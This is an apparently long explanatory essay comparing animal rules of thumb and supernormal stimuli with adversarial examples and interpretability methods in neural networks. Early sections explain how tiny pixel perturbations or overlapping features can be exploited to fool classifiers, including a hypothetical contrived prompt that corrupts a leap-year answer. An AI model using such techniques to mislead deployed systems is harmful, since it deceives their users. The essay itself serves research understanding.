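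In an image, the exaggeration can be too small to see. Suppose a read-out adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each pixel by 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the total by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

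Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers first blamed adversarial inputs on the non-linear parts of networks. They then found that networks can be too linear for inputs far from their training examples, so small changes accumulate through the layers. In the best-known example, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change people could not detect.

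### Images built for a single unit

A researcher can search for the input that most excites a chosen unit in a network. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), a generator produces images, and a search algorithm uses the unit's response to each one to find images that excite it more. For one unit in an image classifier, the best of 1,431,167 natural photographs produced an activation of 40.55, while the optimised image produced 72.42, about 1.8 times as much. The search also found strongly activating images for a large majority of 100 other units. The method needs only a unit's activity, so it can also work on living neurons.

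Monkeys' neurons have supernormal stimuli too. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons often respond to particular kinds of object. They trained a network to predict the activity at each recording site, designed small changes to images that should alter that activity, and showed the results to a monkey. They used the new recordings to improve the network and repeated the cycle over six days. By altering pictures from the category that a site responded to least, such as dogs, they could drive sites to an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most. The altered pictures usually did not look like those categories, so a strong response from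 a "face neuron" is poor evidence that a picture contains anything like a face.

In May 2026 Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied such a search to a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 predicts the brain activity that a video will produce. Bladon and Bent targeted the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Starting from a random pattern, the program adjusted a greyscale image 3,000 times to increase

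predicted activity in the face area − average predicted activity in the rest of the cortex

with a small penalty for very strong patterns. The best image had recognisable facial features.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimised image | +0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times as large as the response to the photograph. But Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, and another might have scored higher, so the search through 1.4 million photographs is better evidence that optimised images produce stronger responses than natural ones. They also measured the model's predictions rather than actual brain responses.

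When Bladon and Bent let the program use colour, the response was almost the same, at +0.343, but the program covered the face with a fine pink and teal texture. They concluded that the texture contributed to the response through quirks of the model. An optimised image can therefore combine an exaggerated cue, like the plover's high-contrast egg, with patterns that have no obvious connection to it.

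### When stored features interfere

Patterns like that texture could instead come from interference, in which one feature makes others appear slightly active. Interference arises when a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its internal state, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely appear together.

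Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the network ignores any reading below 0.5. An ordinary input that fully activates three of the others adds 0.3, which the network ignores. An attacker can activate all 50 at a fifth of their full strength, so that none has an unusual value but together they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, enough for the network to treat the feature as present.

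An exaggerated cue could also mislead a network that follows a general procedure. For example, a network might answer leap-year questions by correctly applying the checks for divisibility by 4, 100 and 400, but have a "divisible by 100" feature that overlaps with features for unrelated topics. A prompt that mentions enough of those topics could make 2096 register as divisible by 100. The network would then apply its correct rule to a wrong input and call 2096 an ordinary year.

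Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is a major cause of adversarial inputs and perhaps the main one. They studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when the features are rarer. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with changes about a tenth the size of a typical input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs. When they trained networks partly on attacked inputs, both vulnerability and superposition fell. In these small networks, at least, changing either one affected the other.

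For larger networks, they could test only whether resistance to attacks affects superposition, because nobody had a way to change superposition directly. They used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of various strengths. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal state from a few features in a large set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more resistant classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers' features overlapped less. Strong attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128, and such attacks can also fool networks, so looking for a large increase is not a reliable way to detect attacks.

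The evidence from small networks is strong, but the ResNet18 result has another possible explanation. Training against attacks may make a classifier stop using fragile cues. It would then have fewer features to store, and the autoencoder's errors would shrink even if the classifier's original mistakes came from the cues themselves. Gorton and Lewis accept that adversarial inputs may have several causes and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

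### Telling the two causes apart

One test is whether the attacker's pattern is a useful cue in ordinary data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabeled them with the wrong labels the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified ordinary images well, so the alterations must have contained information that predicts the label, as a heuristic's cue would. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference can produce the same result, because an attack that works through overlapping features activates many features that are themselves useful.

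Buckner adds that a pattern can be predictive without being a property of the object. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but the lens produced it. He suggests training many kinds of network on the same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be a by-product of one design. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why the same attack often works on several networks, so this comparison helps less against interference.

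Changing the number of units in a network would be a more direct test. A network that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 will get 2100 wrong however many units it has. A network that applies all three leap-year checks but stores them in a crowded space should get 2100 right in a plain question and fail only on contrived prompts, and those failures should become rarer as features get more room. But a large network may use the extra units to represent extra features, so a researcher would have to measure the overlap again after widening the network, and the available measures are indirect.

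Interchange interventions could help explain a single mistake. The researcher would run the network on the attacked input, then restore the network's features to their ordinary values a few at a time. If restoring one strongly exaggerated feature corrects the answer, the network was probably relying on that cue. If the error fades gradually over dozens of weakly active, unrelated features, interference is more likely. The colour image from Bladon and Bent's experiment would be a good test case, because its facial features and texture may raise the response in different ways.

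## Animal rules of thumb and the errors they predict

In most dummy experiments, biologists infer the cue an animal uses from its mistakes. They have also done the reverse: they propose how an animal measures or recognises something, predict a mistake that this mechanism should cause, and then try to induce it.

Many of the proposed mechanisms are rules of thumb, simple decision rules that work well in an animal's usual surroundings. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, treat them as roughly the same as heuristics in human psychology. A bumblebee, for example, seems to leave a cluster of flowers once it has found two empty ones. It remembers only the last few flowers it visited, so the longer it stays, the more often it returns to flowers it has already drained.

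We can predict much more about an animal's behavior from the rule it follows than from the rule's purpose. The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest from six-sided cells, and researchers have seen only 18 arrangements in nests of up to 15 cells. If the wasp were only saving material, 155 arrangements would be equally good. A rule of adding each new cell where the combined age of the existing walls is greatest accounts for all but one of the 18, and the exception could come from a small slip in following the rule.

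Hutchinson and Gigerenzer argue that a rule of thumb can be judged only in a particular environment and by a particular measure, such as accuracy or the amount of information it needs. For example, finding food in a patch should make an animal readier to leave if all patches start out about equally rich, because less food is left. But if some patches are rich and others nearly empty, the find suggests that this patch is rich, so the animal should be readier to stay. A rule that suits one of these environments will therefore do badly in the other.

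### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food on bare salt pans, sometimes travelling as far as 1,200 metres according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. They wander on the way out but run straight home. To do this they use path integration, which means keeping a running total of the direction and length of each stretch they walk. If an ant walks distances *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, at angles *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on from north, its position relative to the nest is

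distance north = *d*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *d*₂ cos *θ*₂ + …

distance east = *d*₁ sin *θ*₁ + *d*₂ sin *θ*₂ + …

The way home is the reverse of that total. The sums work for a path of any shape, so path integration is a general procedure, provided the ant measures its directions and distances correctly. It gets direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A researcher suggested in 1904 that ants use their steps to measure distance, but nobody tested the idea for a century.

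In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf published a test. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they caught the ants, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others short. They then put each ant, carrying food, into a parallel channel and recorded where it stopped running straight and began searching for the nest. If ants measure distance by their steps, then

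distance run home = number of strides on the way out × length of a stride on the way home

The ants on stilts searched at a median of 15.30 metres and the ants on stumps at 5.75 metres, compared with 10.20 metres for ants with normal legs (25 ants per group). The researchers returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their new legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25 metres. Their stride length was now the same on the way out and the way back, so the error cancelled out.

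An ant that timed its walk instead of measuring its steps would also stop short on stumps, because stumps slow it down. Normal ants walked at 0.31 metres a second, so the trip out took about 32 seconds. An ant on stumps, at 0.14 metres a second, would cover 4.5 metres in that time, close to the observed distance. But ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants, at 0.29 metres a second, so they should have stopped after 9.4 metres. They went more than 5 metres further. The stilts were therefore the separating input for these two hypotheses, which would have been hard to tell apart using only stumps.

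The hypothesis predicted the size of the errors less well. In a follow-up paper, the same researchers used high-speed film to measure how much each alteration changed the ants' strides, adjusting for body size and stride rate.

| Legs on the way home | Predicted change in distance | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | +31.5% | +50.0% |
| Feet removed | −15.1% | −31.9% |
| Legs cut at mid-shin | −27.7% | −43.6% |

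Every group missed the nest by more than its stride length could explain. Injury or clumsiness would presumably have shortened all the runs, but the ants on stilts ran too far. In 2006 the researchers had accounted for the discrepancy in these ants by assuming they ran at 0.48 metres a second, well above the measured speed.

A better candidate is optic flow, the movement of the ground across the ant's eyes. An ant on stumps has its eyes closer to the ground, so the ground appears to move faster and the ant may overestimate how far it has gone. Stilts have the opposite effect. *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats optic flow as a second odometer that probably evolved independently of the first. But earlier experiments suggested it contributes less than 8%, and Wittlinger's team had covered the floor with fine grey sand to give the ants little to see.

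### A sound procedure with a fallible sensor

An ant on stilts can add up its path correctly and still miss its nest, because the distances it adds are wrong. Experimenters found this weakness by asking how the ant measures distance. Tests on more winding paths would not have revealed it, since the procedure handles any shape of path.

"Ants count steps" is too crude to predict all of their errors. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that path integration stays accurate when part of the journey crosses hills. A plain step counter would send the ant too far on the way back over level ground, because crossing hills takes more steps than the flat distance requires. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* adds that the odometer registers the length of strides, which varies with speed and load, as well as their number. The ant goes wrong when its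 strides change for a reason the odometer does not register, such as a change in leg length halfway through a trip, and this almost never happens outside an experiment.

The summing is also imperfect. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner found in 1988 that ants make systematic errors in direction, and proposed a rule of thumb to explain them. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, the ant averages the angles of its outward steps, weighted by the distance it moved. Suppose it walks 10 metres north and then 5 metres east. The exact sums place it 26.6° east of north from the nest. The weighted average is (10 × 0° + 5 × 90°) / 15 = 30°, so the ant would set off for home about 3° off course. A rule of thumb can approximate a general procedure well enough to be mistaken for one.

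### Worms and upright stripes

A toad has to decide whether a moving object is something to eat or avoid. From the early 1960s the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved cardboard dummies past common toads and counted their responses. Lengthening a stripe along its direction of movement made it more attractive as prey, within limits, while lengthening it across that direction made it less attractive. A toad would therefore try to catch a stripe that moved lengthwise, like a worm, and largely ignore the same stripe when it moved broadside, whichever way it crossed the toad's view. Large objects that extended in both dimensions triggered avoidance.

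The rule makes a toad hunt cardboard, and it implies that a toad should often overlook a real worm if someone moves it broadside. Ewert also wanted to know how the brain produces the rule. His explanation was roughly a subtraction:

response to prey = excitation from length along the movement − inhibition from length across it

To look for the two terms, Ewert and his colleagues recorded from single nerve cells while dummies moved past. Recordings from the retina found no type of cell that responds only to prey, although biologists had suggested in the 1950s that the frog's eye contains a "bug detector". In toads, the selectivity appeared further into the brain. Some cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, responded more to longer stripes moving lengthwise. Cells in a neighbouring region, the pretectum, responded more to stripes that extended across the direction of movement.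 A third group, tectal cells that he labelled T5.2, fired strongly for the worm-like stripe and weakly for the broadside one, consistent with the toads' behaviour. The formula is only approximate, because the two influences combine non-linearly when a square grows in both dimensions.

Matching activity does not establish that the subtraction takes place, but the proposal also predicts that a toad will treat large objects as prey if its pretectum cannot inhibit its tectum. Ewert's group cut the connection between the two areas, which network researchers would call an ablation. The tectal cells then responded more strongly to larger objects, and the toads became much less selective about prey. They even tried to catch prey when their own movement made the scene shift across their eyes. A toxin that kills nerve cells but spares the fibres passing between them had similar effects, so damage to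 passing fibres alone does not explain the results of the cut.

Other researchers, working from salamanders, disputed this wiring. They argued that different kinds of retinal cell feed separate pathways that combine only in the brainstem. Ewert, a party to the dispute, thought the effects of the pretectal damage were strong evidence against their view.

Experience can also change which objects a toad treats as prey. Hand-fed toads come to accept large moving objects, including the hand. Toads can also tell apart dummies that all count as worms. A toad that sees one dummy repeatedly stops responding to it, but may start again when it sees another. Wang and Ewert (1992), in *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, describe a hierarchy among worm-like dummies in how they restore the response. The rule about length and movement therefore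 predicts an inexperienced toad's first responses better than the same toad's responses after weeks in a laboratory.

### Measuring a nest by crossing a trail

The rock ant *Leptothorax albipennis* lives in flat cracks in rock. When a colony loses its nest, scouts look for a crack large enough for the whole colony. Mallon and Franks proposed in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle* (2000) that a scout measures a crack by walking around in it twice. On the first visit it lays a scent trail that it can tell from other ants' trails, and on the second it senses how often it crosses that trail. In a small crack the two paths are crowded together, so they cross often.

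The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon worked out how often a needle dropped at random on a floor of parallel lines will land across one of them. Similar reasoning gives the area *A* of a surface on which two paths of lengths *L* and *S* lie scattered at random and cross *N* times:

*A* = 2*SL* / (π*N*)

The scouts walked a median of 726 millimetres on the first visit and 498 on the second. With those lengths, a nest of 1,000 square millimetres should produce about 230 crossings and a nest half that size about 460. If each path's length stays about the same from nest to nest, the ant needs no calculation and only has to reject nests where crossings come too often. *The accuracy of Buffon's needle* later reported that scouts do keep the length of the first path constant, whatever the size of the nest.

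Mallon and Franks built nests from cardboard and microscope slides and let colonies choose between them. They used each alternative to the standard-size nest to test a different explanation.

| Alternative to a standard-size nest | Colonies choosing standard size or larger | Colonies choosing the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Half the size | 15 | 1 |
| Five-eighths of the size | 15 | 0 |
| Half the size, with walls of the same total length | 10 | 3 |
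| Standard size, with a barrier down the middle | 6 | 9 |
| Half the size, with half the first trail removed | 12 | 8 |

The nest with long walls would have fooled ants that measured the perimeter, and the barrier would have put off ants that judged size by how far they could walk before hitting a wall, but neither had that effect. For the last test, Mallon and Franks laid a plastic sheet with large holes over the floor of the small nest. They removed it after the scouts had time to lay their trails, which took away about half of each trail. The remaining trail should have produced as many crossings as a full trail in a standard nest, so the colonies should have had no preference.

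The 12-to-8 split fits that prediction but is only weak evidence for it. Even if colonies preferred the larger nest 70% of the time, nearly a quarter of such experiments would have 12 or fewer of the 20 colonies choosing it. The evidence that removing the trail had some effect is stronger, since 8 of 20 colonies chose the half-size nest here, compared with only 4 of 29 in the two tests that left the trail alone.

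It is less clear that the ants respond to crossings. Six of nine scouts slowed down significantly when they crossed their own earlier path, so they seem to notice it. But an ant that judged a nest by how strongly the floor smelled of its own trail would also be fooled by the missing sheet, since a trail of fixed length is twice as dense in half the space. *Embodied Heuristics* presents the crossing rule as established and notes that crossings are 1.96 times as frequent in a nest of half the size, but that figure shows only how well the rule would work if the ants used it. An experimenter would need to vary crossings and smell separately, for instance by keeping the amount of scent constant while changing how the trail is spread out.

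### The wasp that did not always repeat itself

The best-known story of rigid animal behaviour is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she will repeat this forever, and she once did it forty times. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963 and compared the behaviour to a computer's subroutines. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

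Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who saw one wasp repeat the inspection forty times. But when Fabre tested another colony of the same species, the wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on an American wasp, which gave up the inspection after four moves on each of two days and after seven on another. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result.

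In the largest test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Taken literally, the story would have predicted endless loops for all 31. The rule "inspect again whenever the prey has moved" fairly describes what many wasps do at first, but it doesn't predict when they will stop, which varies between species, colonies and individuals.

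The repetition also has uses that the story leaves out. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some go into the burrow to turn round and come out head first, ready to grab the prey. Those wasps need the visit to get the prey inside, unless they learn to turn round at the entrance. When Teschner tested one such species, the wasps learned this after three or four repetitions at most.

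## Reading the rule from a network's internals

Ewert had to record from a toad's brain one nerve cell at a time. Researchers who study a neural network can read every number inside it and change any of them, but there are far too many numbers to read without a plan. So they often start from guesses about the rule:

1. Write down the candidate rules.
2. List the intermediate quantities that each rule needs.
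3. Look for those quantities in the network's internal state.
4. Change them, and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes a rule before looking for where the network carries it out.

### Two candidate rules for leap years

Suppose a network answers leap-year questions, and the candidate rules are "divisible by 4" and the full Gregorian rule. The first depends only on whether the year is divisible by 4. The Gregorian rule also depends on whether it is divisible by 100 and by 400.

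To look for "divisible by 100", researchers run the network on many years, record the residual stream at some layer, and train a probe on the recordings. A simple probe computes

probability that 100 divides the year = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + constant)

where the *h*s are the numbers in the stream, the *w*s are weights that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the probe is right about every new year. This says little, because the prompt already contains the digits "00", and the stream may carry them along whether or not any later layer uses them. Barez and colleagues describe a rich catalogue of such findings from 2016 to 2019, and warn researchers to consider carefully what the mere presence of information can establish.

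Ablation tests whether the network uses the quantity. The researchers replace the part of the stream that the probe reads with its average over many years, so that it no longer distinguishes century years from others. If the answer for 2100 changes from "ordinary" to "leap" while the answers for 2096 and 2099 stay correct, the network was using the quantity as the Gregorian rule requires. If nothing changes, the network may ignore the quantity or hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

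An interchange intervention is a more exact test. It runs the network on one year, the base, and replaces one quantity in that run with its value from a run on another year, the source.

| Base year | Quantity replaced | Source year | Divide-by-4 rule predicts | Gregorian rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2096 | divisible by 100 | 2100 | leap | ordinary |
| 2000 | divisible by 400 | 2100 | leap | ordinary |
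| 2100 | divisible by 400 | 2000 | leap | leap |
| 2099 | divisible by 4 | 2096 | leap | leap |

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the answer the rule predicts / all swaps

Random swaps can make this score as misleading as a random test of years. Suppose the network uses only divisibility by 4, and researchers test the Gregorian rule by swapping "divisible by 100" between random years. The swap never changes the network's answer. The Gregorian rule predicts a different answer only when the base year is divisible by 4 but not by 400 and the source year is divisible by 100, which happens in 99/400 × 1/100 of pairs, or about 0.25%. The rule would therefore get an IIA of about 99.75% even though the network doesn't use it. It would get 0% on swaps like the one in the table's top row.

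A swap can also leave the network in a state that no real year would produce, with "divisible by 100" switched on beside the digits 96. The network's answer in such a state may not reflect how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem.

### Searching for the right directions

These swaps assume that the researchers know where the network keeps each quantity, and it often isn't in any single neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1:

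neuron 1 = 0.94 × input 1 − 0.34 × input 2

neuron 2 = 0.34 × input 1 + 0.94 × input 2

answer "yes" if neuron 1 + neuron 2 > 1.8

The network is right about all four possible inputs. The obvious rule is that it stores each input separately and then checks both. Swapping one neuron's value is a misleading test of this rule, because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give neuron 1 the value it has on (1, 1), the rule predicts "yes", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers "no". If we turn the axes by 20°, one axis carries input 1 alone. A swap along that axis brings the total to 1.88, and the network answers "yes", as the rule predicts.

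Distributed alignment search, or DAS, automates the hunt for such axes. The swap it performs is

new state = base state + *Q*ᵀ*Q* (source state − base state)

where the rows of *Q* are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions, so everything else about the base input stays as it was. The researchers choose a candidate rule, one of its quantities, a layer and a number of directions. The program starts with arbitrary directions, performs many swaps, compares the network's answers with the rule's predictions, and adjusts *Q* to bring the two closer. It never changes the network's own weights. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many directions to use.

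Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that is given four objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "yes" and A, B, C, C is "no". One candidate rule works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another works out only whether the left pair matches before the final step, and a third copies the first object and does all the comparing in the final step. All three rules are right on every input, and so was the network, so no ordinary test could separate them.

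| Intermediate quantity | IIA in layer 1 | IIA in layer 2 | IIA in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score 0.50. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that trained the directions. But the search for the first object's identity had the same advantages and found almost nothing. The 0.90 for the left pair is consistent with the top row, since a network that judges both pairs also judges the left one.

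Even a perfect IIA can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping a quantity that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second gave an IIA of 1.00. But they then found that this quantity split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The network was storing the two words at that point rather than whether the first implied the second, and the score was perfect because swapping both words together had the same effect as swapping the answer. The same split failed on the network that compares pairs of objects, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

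### How much freedom the search should have

DAS requires each quantity to lie along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may instead use any reversible transformation, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves the same task.

Their experiments even matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. The task was to infer that if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, Juana receives it. Flexible transformations reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random, untrained weights. These models had learned nothing, so the transformation must have supplied the rule. A transformation trained on some names failed when tested on others, which makes swaps with new content a useful check.

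With straight directions, IIA rose roughly in step with the trained model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit that they cannot turn it into a formal argument for using only straight directions. Geiger and colleagues found that even ordinary DAS, which uses straight directions, could raise IIA on a random network if its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. An untrained network of the same size therefore makes a good comparison.

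In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) added a single direction to a language model's internal state at four different strengths, and each strength steered the model towards a different task. A direction that represents one quantity at ordinary strengths may therefore have another effect when an attacker makes it stronger than that.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest known general procedure inside a network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole method that small one-layer networks learn for adding on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112.

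The network first places each number *a* on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos *ωa* and sin *ωa*. Here *ω* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the points for *a* and *b*:

cos *ω*(*a* + *b*) = cos *ωa* cos *ωb* − sin *ωa* sin *ωb*

sin *ω*(*a* + *b*) = sin *ωa* cos *ωb* + cos *ωa* sin *ωb*

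This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn makes no difference, so sums above 112 wrap around without any extra step. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* the score

cos *ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *ω*(*a* + *b*) cos *ωc* + sin *ω*(*a* + *b*) sin *ωc*

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With *k* = 1, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998, so a little noise could make it win. With *k* = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The network adds up scores at several frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number in these networks at three to eight.

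These formulas work the same way for sums that did not appear in training, so the procedure covers all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the network's weights and activations, and confirmed their account by ablating chosen frequencies.

They also found that during grokking, the network first memorises its examples, then gradually builds the circular method, and only then discards the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the general method are in place before accuracy on unseen sums jumps, but noise from the memorised answers drowns them out until the last stage. A researcher who looked inside the network just before the jump would have found the right procedure, even though the network still got many new sums wrong.

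### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm and reports that networks with a similar structure often learn a different one, the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the dial, so the network has to give the same answer for opposite directions.

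On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

|cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

so the method has a weak spot that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the exact centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 12 (or 0) and 10. A network that relied on one frequency could not tell these pairs apart. In practice, networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and two numbers that lie opposite each other at one frequency usually don't at another.

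Two networks can therefore give the same answers and have different weaknesses. If someone damaged all but one of the copies, a Pizza network should start failing on nearly opposite pairs, while a Clock network should not. The paper reports that small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch which algorithm it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the solutions share a more abstract algorithm. Even if they do, predicting errors requires the detailed level, because the abstract description leaves out the weak spot.

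### What the internal signs prove

The most obvious sign of a general procedure is that the network contains a quantity the procedure needs. A successful swap shows that the network uses this quantity, but the quantity may not decide every answer, as in the half-trained addition network.

Knowing that a network lacks a quantity would be more useful for predicting failures than knowing that it has one, but researchers can only report that they did not find the quantity in the form they looked for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that multiply on a dial do addition on a circle, as networks that add do. Their method had seemed much messier because analysts used wave patterns suited to addition and saw waves at every frequency. On a dial with a prime number of positions, every number except 0 is a power of a single, suitably chosen number, and multiplying two numbers adds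 their exponents. With 7 positions and powers of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they saw a few clear frequencies instead.

Another sign is how the network divides the computation. If many units each handle a narrow range of inputs, as some neurons in language models do for arithmetic, ablating one should cause errors only in its range. If the network relies on one shared quantity, ablating it should cause errors everywhere. This pattern helps predict which inputs will fail together, but it doesn't show whether the rule is general. A network that identifies leap years only by the remainder on division by 4 uses a single shared quantity and gets 2100 wrong, while a table with 400 narrow rows gets every year right.

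General procedures should also survive irrelevant changes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, study a task in which a model says whether an item's price falls between two limits. The rule is

answer "yes" if lower limit < price and price < upper limit

and the currency plays no part in it. Yet replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy. They assume that a model with a systematic solution would keep answering correctly, which is reasonable but leaves two possibilities open when it doesn't. The comparison itself may depend on the dollar sign, or the model may compare numbers properly after misreading them, like an ant on stilts that adds up its path correctly from wrong distances. Swapping in a price from a dollar prompt would help, since that should repair the answer only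 if the comparison still works. When a mechanism does survive, the result covers only the changes that someone tried. The divide-by-4 rule survives any change of font or wording.

A similar experiment can test whether a network reuses a quantity across formats. Researchers can take the quantity for "divisible by 100" from a prompt that spells out "twenty-one hundred" and put it into one that contains the digits 2096. If the answer becomes "ordinary", the network uses the same quantity for both formats, and a flaw that appears in one will probably appear in the other. However, a network can reuse a part without applying the same rule. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that contributes the word "John" for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the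 author of the fourth Gospel. Reuse within one network also differs from the same method appearing in separate networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures. This suggests that training tends to produce this method, but not that either network could handle the other's inputs.

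### Can people read single neurons?

If single neurons had clear meanings, researchers could list a network's quantities instead of guessing at them. For years the evidence was discouraging, and a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, has since changed his mind. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

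Cammarata attributes the earlier results to weak tools and design flaws in older networks, and thinks most apparent mixtures result from growth in what a neuron detects. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored.

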